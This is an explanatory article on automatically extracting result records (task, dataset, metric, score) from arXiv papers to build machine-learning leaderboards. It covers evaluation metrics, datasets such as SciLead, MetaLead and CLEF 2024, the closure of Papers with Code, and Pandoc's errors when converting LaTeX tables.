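# Extracting task, dataset, metric and score records from arXiv papers to track state-of-the-art results

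## What a result record is and why people collect them

Machine-learning researchers compare methods by running them on shared tests and publishing the scores. These scores are spread across the tables and text of a very large number of papers, many of them on arXiv, an online repository where authors post their work for anyone to read. To learn which method does best on a given test, someone has to find the relevant papers and copy out the numbers. A result record consists of one task, one dataset, one metric and one score, all taken from one paper. Extracting these records by machine is a form of information extraction, the part of natural language processing (NLP, the handling of human language by computers) that turns text into structured data. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, call the whole process of turning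 papers into rankings automatic leaderboard generation.

### The four fields

Timmer and colleagues illustrate the idea with two papers that each introduced a language model. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the same name to restore damaged text. In *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019) presented UniLM, which was trained on several kinds of word prediction at once. Both teams tested their models on SQuAD 2.0, and their results fill the four fields as follows.

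The task is the problem that the model has to solve. Here it is question answering, in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. The dataset is the fixed collection of examples. According to Stanford, SQuAD 2.0 combines 100,000 questions from an earlier version with more than 50,000 unanswerable ones that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable. The metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number, and the score is that number. SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a human one, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Researchers use the same two names when they score extraction systems, but there they compare extracted records with correct ones.

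Lewis and colleagues print BART's result in a single table cell, 86.1/89.2, under the heading "EM/F1". That one cell yields two records.

| Model | Task | Dataset | Metric | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Question answering | SQuAD 2.0 | Exact match | 86.1 | Lewis and colleagues |
| BART | Question answering | SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | 89.2 | Lewis and colleagues |
| UniLM | Question answering | SQuAD 2.0 | Exact match | 80.5 | Dong and colleagues |
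| UniLM | Question answering | SQuAD 2.0 | F1 | 83.4 | Dong and colleagues |

Even this simple case is easy to record incorrectly. The column beside BART's SQuAD 2.0 result gives its result on the older SQuAD 1.1, where its F1 is 94.6, so anyone who overlooks the version number records a score 5.4 points too high. The table also lists four baseline models, whose scores belong to other papers. UniLM's 80.5/83.4 in this table matches the UniLM paper, but BERT's exact-match score is 79.0 here and 78.9 in the UniLM paper.

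UniLM has a second, better result. Dong and colleagues had the model write nine million additional practice questions, trained on those first, and reached 84.7 exact match and 87.6 F1. A rule of "take the best score" would put 87.6 in the record, but the four fields would not show that this score came from training on the extra questions. The fields also do not show that the UniLM scores come from the development set, the portion of a dataset that researchers may consult while still adjusting a model.

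Notation for these records varies. *Overview of the CLEF 2024 SimpleText Task 4* (D'Souza, Kabongo and colleagues, 2024), a report on a record extraction competition, uses (T, D, M, S). *Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses TDMR, with R for result instead of S for score. Most papers with any records have several, and the competition's training data averaged 6.93 combinations of task, dataset and metric per paper.

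### Leaderboards and the state of the art

A leaderboard ranks results that share the same task, dataset and metric. The two F1 records in the table above make a leaderboard of two papers, with BART first at 89.2. The state of the art is the best result reported so far on a given leaderboard, so it depends on which papers someone has entered. The BART paper's own table lists 89.4 for RoBERTa, a model from a third paper, and BART drops to second once someone enters that paper.

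Ranking results also requires knowing whether higher or lower scores are better, which the record doesn't include. Higher is better for F1, but lower is better for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On the dialogue dataset ConvAI2, for example, BART's perplexity of 11.85 beat the previous best system's 17.51.

Many possible leaderboards would hold only one paper. To build a reference collection called SciLead, Şahinuç and colleagues read 43 NLP papers and recorded by hand every result that the papers' own methods achieved. They found 138 distinct combinations of task, dataset and metric, of which 76 appeared in only one paper and 27 in at least three. They had chosen the papers from well-populated leaderboards, so a random sample would probably overlap less.

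Most of the demand for result records comes from researchers. Someone proposing a method needs to know which scores it must beat, and a newcomer to a problem wants to see quickly which approaches perform best. D'Souza and colleagues add that the scores are in the running text of articles, where software cannot sort and compare them.

### Source files and language models

For many papers, arXiv holds both the PDF that people read and the LaTeX source the author wrote. LaTeX is a markup language with commands for headings, formulas and tables. It separates the cells in each table row with a marker, so a program can tell which column a number is in. A PDF stores characters at positions on a page, so a program has to work out the columns from the spacing. Timmer and colleagues consider this difference less important than it was, because tools for recovering the structure of PDFs have matured.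 LaTeX source is also not always available, and Şahinuç and colleagues obtained it for 36 of their 43 papers.

The newer extraction systems rely on language models, which are neural networks trained on a large body of text to predict words. One of two common ways to apply such a model to papers is prompting, which means writing an instruction in ordinary language, adding the text of the paper and reading the model's reply. Prompting does not change the model. Şahinuç and colleagues prompt the model to return task, dataset, metric and result in a fixed format, for "only the best results obtained by proposed methods of the paper not baselines". A prompt without worked examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few is called few-shot.

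Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task, which changes its internal parameters. For UniLM's question-answering result, Dong and colleagues trained the general model on SQuAD until it could mark where an answer starts and ends. For record extraction, the examples are papers paired with their correct records, and a fine-tuned system needs a great many. D'Souza and colleagues supplied nearly 8,000 such papers for training. The organisers labelled them by matching arXiv texts to records that volunteers had already entered on a public website, rather than by reading the papers afresh. This shortcut, known as distant supervision, passes the website's faults into the training data.

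### Leaderboards kept by hand

People had to build leaderboards by entering scores by hand before extraction systems had any training data. NLP-progress, a community-maintained collection of pages on GitHub, tracked the best results on language tasks. The first dataset for training leaderboard extractors, from 2019, took its labels from those pages. The website Papers with Code covered all of machine learning and linked each paper to its software.

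Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor ran Papers with Code through their London start-up, Atlas ML. Stojnic had been an early core developer at Wikipedia, according to Entrepreneur First, the start-up investor that backed them. The site worked somewhat like Wikipedia, with researchers submitting code and results for their own papers and software filling in part of the rest. In February 2019 it had more than 950 tasks, 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). The project joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2019, as Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) later confirmed. Facebook did not disclose a price, and the $40 million that International Business Times mentioned was speculation.

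Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA, a newer competitor, the shutdown took place on 24 and 25 July and also ended the site's public API. The site relaunched in 2026. Papers with Code's GitHub page still offers the old site's full dataset, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a copy with about 576,000 papers, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 15,000 datasets.

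The archive's evaluation tables, which contain the leaderboards, have only about 2,250 rows, but a row must hold many results, because the competition's training set alone, taken from the same site in December 2023, has about 55,000 combinations of task, dataset and metric, with each combination counted once for every paper it appears in.

The closure of Papers with Code matters more to extraction research than to most of the site's users. Five of the seven datasets that Timmer and colleagues survey took their labels from the site, so much of the field's training and testing now relies on a frozen database.

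### Why hand curation fell behind

Volume is the plainest reason. Timmer and colleagues report that arXiv received nearly a quarter of a million papers in 2024, or somewhat under 700 a day, across all subjects. Şahinuç and colleagues put the rate at around 100 a day for Computation and Language, the category that holds most NLP papers. If half of those papers report results, with the seven combinations per paper found in the competition data, curators would face about 350 new records a day in that category alone. Each record needs someone who can read the table correctly. This rough estimate may be low, because the seven comes from a site whose entries were incomplete.

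Şahinuç and colleagues checked one Papers with Code entry by hand and found it incomplete and partly wrong. The entry was for a 2018 paper by Xin and colleagues on labelling the words of a sentence, which reports six results: recognising names in English, German, Spanish and Dutch, splitting sentences into phrases, and tagging parts of speech. The entry lacked the German, Spanish and Dutch results and assigned the phrase-splitting score to the wrong dataset, so only two of the six were recorded correctly. A single paper cannot give an error rate for the site, but Şahinuç and colleagues concluded from their wider analysis that a large portion of such community leaderboards were incomplete and that some held incorrect information.

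They attribute the gaps to the way volunteers work. People enter the results that interest them, usually on the benchmarks they follow, and skip the rest of the paper. More volunteers would help with the backlog, but they would be just as selective. The list of leaderboards is also never complete, because papers keep introducing tasks and datasets, and someone has to notice that a new leaderboard is needed before anyone can fill it.

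### From paper to leaderboard

A program that does this work goes through roughly six steps, though systems divide them differently. It first converts the LaTeX or PDF file into text, which for BART's results means keeping 86.1/89.2 attached to the right row and column. It then selects the passages likely to contain results, because a whole paper may be too long or contain too much irrelevant text. Şahinuç and colleagues, for example, cut each paper into pieces of 2,000 characters and retrieve those closest in meaning to the query "Main task, datasets and evaluation metrics". Next it extracts the records with a prompted or fine-tuned language model or, in older systems, with classifiers and hand-written rules. It then normalises the names, so that "extractive QA" in one paper and "question answering" in another count as one task. After that, it can merge the new records into existing leaderboards,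 or open a new one where none fits, and sort the scores from best to worst according to the metric. Finally, a person or a program has to check each record against the paper, preferably before it enters the ranking, to confirm for example that BART's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 is recorded as 89.2 and not as 89.4, which is RoBERTa's score from the row above.

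## How extraction accuracy is measured

Researchers test an extraction system by comparing the records it returns with reference records, a list of correct records already compiled for the same papers. The published accuracy depends on the system, but also on who compiled the reference records, how closely names and numbers must match, and how the researchers average scores over papers.

### Precision, recall and F1

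Suppose a paper has four reference records and a system extracts five records, three of which are correct. Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of reference records that the system found, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = (2 × 0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

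Most papers multiply precision, recall and F1 by 100, so scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.67 are reported as 60, 75 and 67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a system that extracts only one record, correctly, from a paper containing 100 has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.01. Their ordinary average is about 0.50, but F1 is 0.02.

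F1 also equals twice the number of correct records divided by the combined length of the two lists, here 6/9. Swapping the lists therefore leaves F1 unchanged, and a low F1 can mean that the system missed records or that the reference list contains mistakes. F1 also gives false and missing records the same weight, although they affect leaderboards differently. A false record with a very high score puts the wrong paper at the top, whereas a missing record changes the state of the art only if it was the best result.

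### When two records count as the same

Şahinuç and colleagues use exact tuple match, which counts a record as correct only if its task, dataset, metric and score all agree with one reference record. They also report individual item match, which compares the tasks, datasets, metrics and scores found in a paper as four separate lists. Results are much worse for whole records than for single fields. A system that got each field right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 66% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in their tests, had F1 values of 87 to 91 for task, dataset and metric names, 69 for scores and 55 for whole records.

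Item match also doesn't measure whether a system combines items into the correct records. If a system swapped BART's F1 scores on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0, every item would still match, but both records would be wrong.

Exact matching can mark a correct record wrong. Kardas, Czapla and colleagues presented a pipeline for extracting results from papers in *AxCell* (2020). In *AMATU@Simpletext2024*, Staudinger, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2024) ran AxCell for the competition that D'Souza and colleagues organised at CLEF 2024, a European evaluation conference. One test paper has a reference record of 95.02 percent correct for image classification on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. AxCell returned a percentage error of 4.98. The two results are equivalent, since 100 − 4.98 = 95.02, but exact matching marks AxCell's record wrong because its metric and score differ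 from the reference as text.

AxCell's other two records for this paper are wrong. Its CIFAR-100 error of 20.7 corresponds to 79.3 percent correct, which does not match 76.85. Its third record is for labelling the regions of street scenes, a task the paper does include, but AxCell attached the wrong dataset to it. Exact matching finds 0 correct records out of 3, so F1 is 0. A reader who recognised the CIFAR-10 result would count 1 correct record out of 3 extracted and 1 out of 2 in the reference, for an F1 of 0.40.

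Some differences of this kind are easy to remove in advance. When building leaderboards, Şahinuç and colleagues strip percentage signs and multiply values between 0 and 1 by 100, which would make 0.9502 match 95.02. Converting an error rate to an accuracy would also require a rule linking the two metrics.

Partial matching is a more general remedy. D'Souza and colleagues compared each extracted field with the reference using thefuzz, a Python library that rates how similar two strings are. This can accept "F1-score" for "F1", but it can also accept wrong answers, since "SQuAD 1.1" and "SQuAD 2.0" share seven of their nine characters and 89.2 differs from 89.4 in only one digit. Partial matching is reasonable for names but almost useless for checking scores.

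The two rules gave opposite rankings in the competition's first phase. Only two teams took part: the Vienna group that ran AxCell, and a Hannover group, including two of the organisers, that fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B.

| System | Overall F1, exact match | Overall F1, partial match | F1 for scores only, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxCell | 21.13 | 22.62 | 9.34 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 19.50 | 28.88 | 1.87 |

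AxCell is slightly ahead of Mistral under exact matching but well behind it under partial matching. The overall figure is the average of the F1 values for the four fields, so it does not measure how many records were completely right. Mistral's F1 for scores was 1.87, so it can have produced very few complete records, even if its task names were accurate. AxCell found about five times as many of the scores, which a leaderboard needs to rank papers.

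### ROUGE and papers without results

D'Souza and colleagues also scored each system's output as if it were a summary, using a family of measures called ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the single words a generated text shares with a reference text, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

Word overlap is a poor way to score extracted records because the most important part of a record is one short number. If a system returns "Question answering, SQuAD 2.0, F1, 89.4" and the correct score is 89.2, five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.83 even though the record would put a false result on the leaderboard.

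The test papers without results caused a larger distortion. For these the correct answer is the single word "unanswerable", and a system that returns it overlaps perfectly with the reference. In the competition's second phase, 548 of the 789 test papers (69.5%) had no results, so a program that always answered "unanswerable" would have a ROUGE-1 of about 69 without extracting anything. One of the Vienna team's systems, which combined GPT-3.5 with a filter for papers without results, came very close to this, with a ROUGE-1 of 68.81 and an exact-match F1 of 0.30. In the first phase, where 46.3% of the papers had no results, a similar system had a ROUGE-1 of 45.05 and an F1 of 0.50. ROUGE-2 was a better indicator of this problem, at 0.14 in the second phase, because a one-word answer contains no pairs of words.

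The organisers reported accuracy on this yes-or-no question separately, as the share of papers that a system correctly classified as having or lacking results. Always answering "unanswerable" gives 69.5% in the second phase, so scores should be compared with that baseline. The question was also fairly easy, because D'Souza and colleagues drew the papers without results at random from arXiv subjects unrelated to AI, machine learning and statistics. Staudinger and colleagues reached 83% on the 100 validation papers just by checking whether the results section contained a table. A curator would have more trouble with machine-learning surveys and theory papers, which use the same vocabulary as experimental papers but have no new scores to record.

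*LEGOBENCH* (Singh, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can fill in a leaderboard. Given a task, a dataset and a metric, the model generates a table of methods and scores. A program extracts the names and numbers from the table and computes three percentages instead of ROUGE. Method recall is the share of the reference methods that appear in the table. Method precision is the share of the listed methods that are correct, and score precision is the number of correct scores divided by the number of listed methods.

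### Closed and open domain

Extraction is easier when a system chooses names from a list than when it has to find them itself. Timmer and colleagues call the task closed-domain when the possible answers are fixed in advance and open-domain when the system may return new ones. They distinguish two closed-domain versions. With predefined entities, the system has lists of tasks, datasets and metrics and may combine them freely. With predefined tuples, it may return only combinations that are already on a list. If that list contains F1 on SQuAD 2.0 and exact match on SQuAD 1.1, the system cannot record exact match on SQuAD 2.0, even though both names appear in the list.

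A closed list also simplifies scoring. Every name has one official spelling, so exact comparison works, whereas an open-domain system may return a correct name in a form the reference does not use.

The length of the list of names also matters. In the closed test by Şahinuç and colleagues, the list came from the test collection itself and held 23 tasks, 71 datasets and 26 metrics, so every name on it was the right answer for at least one of the 43 papers. The CLEF training data, which are closer to a working leaderboard site, have 4,795 dataset names. Şahinuç and colleagues also ran a harder test with some names removed from the list, and another, the cold start, in which the system began with an empty list and added names as it processed papers. The order of the papers can affect a cold start because the first spelling the system finds becomes the standard one, so they averaged the results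 over three random orders.

The CLEF competition drew a related distinction between a "few-shot" phase, in which the combinations of task, dataset and metric in the test papers also occurred in the training data, and a "zero-shot" phase, in which they did not. These terms did not refer to the number of examples in a prompt. The Vienna team's submissions, for instance, included a prompt without examples in the few-shot phase and a prompt with examples in the zero-shot phase.

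Timmer and colleagues recommend that researchers report both closed-domain and open-domain results, since most real uses fall between the two. A leaderboard site, for example, has a long list of known names, but new ones appear every day.

### Reference records from community websites

Most reference records come from distant supervision. Hou, Jochim and colleagues built the first such dataset, NLP-TDMS, from the NLP-progress pages (*Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores for Scientific Leaderboards*, 2019). They collected the leaderboards and the papers behind them, merged variant names such as "F-score" and "Fscore" by hand, and kept only the best result from each paper on each leaderboard. The dataset contains 332 papers, 848 records and 168 leaderboards.

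For most experiments, Hou and colleagues then dropped every leaderboard with fewer than five papers, which left 77 leaderboards and 606 records. This removed all the records from 90 papers, which they labelled "Unknown". These papers do report results, unlike the "unanswerable" papers in the CLEF data. Every leaderboard in the test half also appears in the training half, so the main test is closed-domain with predefined tuples.

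Later datasets took their labels from Papers with Code. Kardas and colleagues released one set for training and another for evaluation, which has 2,802 records from 516 papers. For the much larger LEGOBench, Singh and colleagues collected 11,470 leaderboards with 70,559 entries in June 2023. About 39% of the entries could not be matched to arXiv papers, which left 43,105. Some listed papers had no arXiv identifier, and the collection of arXiv papers ended in July 2022, almost a year before the leaderboards were collected. Unlike the other sets, LEGOBench includes the name of the method that achieved each score.

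The CLEF 2024 corpus contains about 14,600 papers, of which roughly 9,000 have records and 5,600 do not. The number of records is uncertain. *Effective Context Selection in LLM-based Leaderboard Generation* (2024), in which Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer first described the corpus, gives an average of 5.12 combinations per training paper, but the later figure for almost the same papers is 6.93. The 2024 paper that introduced the corpus also lists 415,788 combinations in total, which would be 52 per paper, so that total is presumably a count of something else.

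These datasets contain gaps and errors that volunteers left, which lower the scores of systems that extract results more thoroughly than the volunteers did. For example, the entry for the paper by Xin and colleagues had only three of six results, one of them under the wrong dataset. If a system extracted all six correctly, only two would match this entry, giving a precision of 0.33, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.44. A system that copied the faulty entry would score 1.00 on all three.

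Labels can also be worded differently from the papers they describe. D'Souza and colleagues checked how often labels from Papers with Code appear word for word in the papers. In the training data, they found 60% of the tasks, 59% of the scores, 45% of the datasets and 43% of the metrics. Papers with Code also kept variants such as "F1", "F-score" and "F-measure" as separate metrics, so a label may reflect a volunteer's habits rather than the paper's wording. A system that copies names faithfully from the text can match fewer than half of the metric labels exactly. If the four percentages were independent, only about 7% of the records could match in all four fields. They are probably not independent, so the true figure may be higher, but the differences in wording help to explain the low scores in the competition.

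Naming habits don't explain the missing scores as well. Some will be conversions, such as an error rate that a volunteer entered as an accuracy, and others may have been lost when the organisers turned the papers into text. The 59% may be too high, because a short number such as 95 can appear in a paper for an unrelated reason.

Public labels can also leak into training data. Staudinger and colleagues found after the competition's deadline that about 5% of its test data overlapped with AxCell's training data, because both came from Papers with Code. They add that language models may also have been trained on the site's entries, and outsiders can rarely check this.

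### Reference records made by hand

The alternative is to read the papers, as Şahinuç and colleagues did for the 43 in SciLead. They also gave each task, dataset and metric a single name, which removes most of the problems described above. But SciLead is small. It keeps only the best result of each paper's own method, for a total of 295 records. Each paper accounts for 2.3 percentage points of a per-paper average, so a difference of two or three points between systems can come from a single paper.

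Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026), in *METALEAD*, recorded every result they could find in the text and tables of the same 43 papers, for a total of 3,568, or about 83 per paper. Of these, 1,919 belong to baselines, 809 to the methods that the papers propose and 840 to variations of those methods. MetaLead labels each result with one of these three types. It also lists the training and test datasets separately, so a reader can tell whether a model was tested on the same dataset it was trained on.

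Precision and recall depend heavily on which results a benchmark counts as correct. A system that extracted all 3,568 MetaLead results perfectly would have a precision of about 8% against SciLead, because only 295 of them would count as correct. A system that followed SciLead's rule of returning only the best results would have a recall of about 8% against MetaLead.

Hand annotation still involves judgement. Two annotators independently labelled the type of each result in five papers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. After refining the instructions, they reached 0.94 on five more papers, and one person labelled the rest. Some papers were ambiguous. One proposed four variants of a model without making clear which was the main method, and another called a method a baseline in the text but labelled it "Ours" in the table.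 MetaLead also leaves out results that appear only in figures, because it is often impossible to read exact values from a graph.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Papers | Records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP-TDMS | NLP-progress | 332 | 848, or 606 without small leaderboards | All but the best result per paper and leaderboard |
| AxCell evaluation set | Papers with Code | 516 | 2,802 | Results that volunteers did not enter |
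| LEGOBench | Papers with Code | Not stated | 70,559, of which 43,105 have an arXiv paper | Papers outside arXiv or after July 2022 |
| CLEF 2024 | Papers with Code | About 9,000 with records, 5,600 without | About 55,000 in the training part | Results that volunteers did not enter |
| SciLead | One annotator | 43 | 295 | Baselines, variations and weaker results |
| MetaLead | Its authors | 43 | 3,568 | Results shown only in figures |

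Before MetaLead existed, Timmer and colleagues recommended SciLead for precise evaluation and LEGOBench for evaluation at scale. They noted that both sets cover only the best results.

### Averaging over papers

Papers differ greatly in how many results they report, so average recall depends on whether each paper or each record counts equally. Suppose one paper has two reference records and a system finds both, while another has ten and the system finds two. Recall is 1.00 for the first paper and 0.20 for the second, for an average of 0.60. Pooling the records gives 4 found out of 12, or a recall of 0.33.

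Timmer and colleagues found such a gap when they repeated one of the exact-match experiments by Şahinuç and colleagues, who had reported a recall of 47.53 averaged over papers. The same output had a recall of 34.92 over all records together. The pooled figure is lower because the system found a smaller share of the records in papers with many results than in papers with few. The pooled figure is more useful for someone filling a database, because it is the share of all results that the database would include. The per-paper figure is a better guide to how the system does on a typical paper.

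Statisticians usually call the pooled version a micro average. A macro average computes a value for each group, such as each leaderboard, and then weights the groups equally. Extraction researchers use these terms less consistently. Timmer and colleagues believe that most published "micro" scores are averages over papers, and they define the term that way in their own formulas. Their macro score averages over classes within each paper, then over papers. Other groups average over leaderboards, and many papers don't specify the method.

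Macro averages over leaderboards show whether a system handles rare ones. The most common combination of task, dataset and metric in the CLEF training data, top-1 accuracy for image classification on ImageNet, occurs 524 times, while the average combination occurs fewer than five times. A system that learned only the popular leaderboards could still have a decent micro average. AxCell's F1 for such combinations on its own test set was 56.1 as a micro average and 43.5 as a macro average.

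Even F1 can depend on whether it is computed before or after averaging over papers. Şahinuç and colleagues average precision and recall over papers and then compute F1 from the two averages. The published MetaLead figures seem to come from computing F1 for each paper and then averaging. In the closed-domain test, GPT-4.1 averaged 46.04 in precision and 38.16 in recall, which would give an F1 of 41.73, but Timmer, Bölücü and Wan report 40.21. The gap is only 1.5 points, but some papers claim improvements of that size.

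### Measuring whole leaderboards

Şahinuç and colleagues introduced four measures that compare finished leaderboards, because record-level scores do not show directly whether the final rankings are usable. MetaLead also uses these measures. In the formulas below, N is the number of reference leaderboards, and each sum runs over all of them.

Leaderboard recall = (reference leaderboards that the system also built) / N

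Paper coverage = (1/N) × sum of [(reference papers that the system placed on the leaderboard) / (all reference papers on it)]

Result coverage = (1/N) × sum of [(reference scores that the system placed on the leaderboard) / (all reference scores on it)]

Average overlap compares the order of the papers. For one leaderboard, let G(d) be the top d papers in the reference ranking and M(d) the top d papers in the system's ranking. The agreement at depth d is the share of papers that the two sets have in common:

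A(d) = |G(d) ∩ M(d)| / d

Average overlap = (1/k) × [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(k)]

Here k is the length of the shorter ranking, and the final figure is the average over all reference leaderboards.

Three papers in SciLead, here called A, B and C, report F1 scores of 91.85, 91.26 and 91.21 for recognising names in English news text, so the reference ranking is A, B, C. If a system misreads B's score as 92.26, its ranking is B, A, C. The top papers differ, so A(1) = 0. The top two contain the same papers, so A(2) = 2/2 = 1, and likewise A(3) = 3/3 = 1. The average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Leaderboard recall and paper coverage are both 1.00 because the system built the leaderboard and placed all three papers on it, but result coverage is 0.67 because one of the three scores is wrong.

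If the system misreads C's score as 91.31 instead, the ranking becomes A, C, B. The agreements are 1, 1/2 and 1, and the average overlap is 0.83. A mistake near the top lowers the average overlap more, which suits a leaderboard whose readers mostly want to know which paper is first. Kendall's tau, which Singh and colleagues use for the ranking tasks in LEGOBench, weights every pair of papers equally, so it is 0.33 for both rankings.

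All four measures average over the reference leaderboards only, so they do not penalise a system for building leaderboards that should not exist. Paper coverage and result coverage also do not penalise a wrong paper on a real leaderboard, although average overlap does if that paper ranks high enough. Average overlap can also penalise a correct ranking when scores are tied. Two of the same three SciLead papers score 97.55 for part-of-speech tagging, and a system that lists them in the opposite order to the reference can lose marks.

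The minimum number of papers per leaderboard also affects the results. When Şahinuç and colleagues lowered this minimum from three to two, the number of leaderboards rose from 27 to 62, and GPT-4 Turbo's leaderboard recall in the closed setting fell from 100 to 85. MetaLead has no minimum and includes 283 leaderboards, many for unusual pairings of training and test data.

A short list can also score high on average overlap despite missing papers, because k is the length of the shorter ranking. If a system puts only paper A on the name-recognition leaderboard, k is 1 and the average overlap is a perfect 1.00, but paper coverage is 0.33.

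## Turning LaTeX into readable text: Pandoc, other converters and their errors

Source conversion, the first step in extraction, turns a paper's LaTeX or PDF file into plain text, Markdown, HTML or XML, and later steps work only from its output. If the converter drops the 89.2 from BART's row, no later step can recover it. If it moves the 94.6 for SQuAD 1.1 under the heading for SQuAD 2.0, the extracted record will be false even if the extractor makes no mistakes.

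### What an arXiv source package contains

Anyone can download a paper's LaTeX source from arXiv as a compressed archive. A typical archive holds a main `.tex` file, further `.tex` files for sections or large tables, style files with formatting commands, and images. The main file includes the others with commands such as `\input`, so a program that reads only the main file may miss all the results tables.

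In *TEXOCR*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn page images back into LaTeX, which required pages paired with their source. They downloaded the archives of papers from January 2022 to October 2025 and followed the links between files to merge each paper's reachable `.tex` files into one document. This also left out abandoned drafts that authors forgot to delete. The training set has 57,000 papers with 231,000 tables, about four per paper.

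Not every paper has such an archive. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) reports that each year from 2022 to 2024, between 79.4% and 84.2% of papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three large machine-learning conferences, had an arXiv identifier, so a system that reads only arXiv misses about a fifth of them. The share with LaTeX source must be somewhat lower, because some authors upload only a PDF.

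Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2023) searched arXiv by title for the 5,361 papers in their collection for *ORKG-Leaderboards*, a system that assigns combinations of task, dataset and metric to papers, and found LaTeX for about 79%. That share may be higher than for papers in general, because the collection came from Papers with Code, whose listings favour papers already on arXiv, though a title search can also miss renamed papers.

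### How Pandoc works

Pandoc is a library and command-line tool for converting one markup format into another (MacFarlane, 2025, *Pandoc User's Guide*). Kabongo and colleagues converted their LaTeX files with it, as did *Effective Context Selection in LLM-based Leaderboard Generation* for the corpus that the CLEF competition later used.

A Pandoc reader translates the input into its document model, a tree of headings, paragraphs, tables and other parts. A writer then turns the tree into the output format. Because every reader produces the same kind of tree, Pandoc can convert any input format to any output format without a separate program for each pair.

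In one of Pandoc's official tests, a small LaTeX table becomes a head, a body and a list of column alignments. Each cell has its text, a row span and a column span. Both spans are 1 for an ordinary cell, while a heading merged across two columns has a column span of 2. Pandoc has represented tables this way only since version 2.10, released in June 2020. According to that version's release notes, most of Pandoc's readers and writers did not yet support the new form.

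Pandoc reads LaTeX source without running TeX, the typesetting program that turns LaTeX into a PDF. TeX executes the code of each package a paper loads, whereas Pandoc needs either its own code for the package's commands or a definition it can read. It has built-in code for several common packages, including siunitx, which formats numbers and units. It handles everything else by a few general rules, which explain most of the errors below.

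### What happens to macros, included files and tables

Authors often define their own commands, called macros, for names and formatting they repeat. For example, `\newcommand{\sq}{SQuAD 2.0}` lets them write `\sq` instead of the dataset's name. According to the *LaTeX macros* section of Pandoc's manual, Pandoc reads these definitions and applies them. In one official test, `\my` is defined as `\phi`, and Pandoc converts `\my+\my` to `\phi+\phi`.

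Pandoc's LaTeX reader has changed over time, so the version matters. According to its release notes, Pandoc 2.14 improved support for nested definitions, siunitx and `\xspace`, which many authors put at the end of a macro for a model's name. The reader's change log shows further repairs in November 2025, one of which the developer reversed the same day.

Pandoc can apply a macro only if it finds the definition, and many authors keep theirs in a separate style file. Pandoc 3.6 looks for style files and files named in `\input` commands in the folder where it was started, unless a system setting lists other folders. If it cannot find a file, it logs a message and continues as though the file were empty. A pipeline that starts Pandoc in the wrong folder can therefore lose every table stored in a separate file and still produce a document with a title, an abstract and several pages of text.

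Pandoc can lose more content to an unknown command than to an unknown environment (a LaTeX block between `\begin` and `\end`). Authors often shrink a wide table to the page width with `\resizebox`, which is not in the command lists of Pandoc 3.6. Pandoc keeps an unlisted command as untranslated LaTeX if the `raw_tex` option is on, and otherwise drops the command and its arguments. The table is one of the arguments of `\resizebox`, so the code implies that the whole table disappears when the option is off. The `adjustbox` environment does the same job and is also unlisted, but the table inside it survives because Pandoc converts the contents of an unknown environment and skips only the opening and closing lines, which it notes in the log.

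Some column types also cause errors. Pandoc 3.8.1 recognises the column letters l, c, r, p, m, b and X, but not S (from siunitx) or D (from another package), which both align numbers at the decimal point. The table reader fails on these letters, and Pandoc falls back on its rule for unknown environments. The cells should then come out as running text with stray ampersands between them, which keeps the numbers but loses the column structure. In *Conversion(latex->xhtml)*, a user named vaishu (2015) reported that a table with D columns and merged headings did not convert, although simple tables did.

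Pandoc has lost text from merged table cells. In *Table conversion from LaTeX missing multirow strings*, CS (2021) posted a two-row table in which `\multirow` stretched the word "hello" over both rows of the first column. Pandoc 2.9.2.1 kept the table's shape and second column but left both cells in the first column empty. Albert Krewinkel replied that support had arrived in version 2.10.1. Merged cells in results tables often hold dataset names, so users of the older version would have got correct scores with no dataset beside them.

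Current versions read both `\multirow` and `\multicolumn`, the command for merging cells horizontally, and accept a `\multirow` inside a `\multicolumn` but not the reverse. They also handle tables nested inside a cell, which authors sometimes use to break a long heading over two lines. They parse the inner table as a unit, so they do not confuse its column separators with those of the outer table.

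Even when a converter reads a merged cell correctly, the output format may not preserve it. Horn and Keuper (2026), in *Benchmarking PDF Parsers on Table Extraction with LLM-based Semantic Evaluation*, point out that Markdown, unlike HTML, has no notation for cells that span rows or columns, so a converter that writes Markdown has to repeat the text or pad the row with empty cells.

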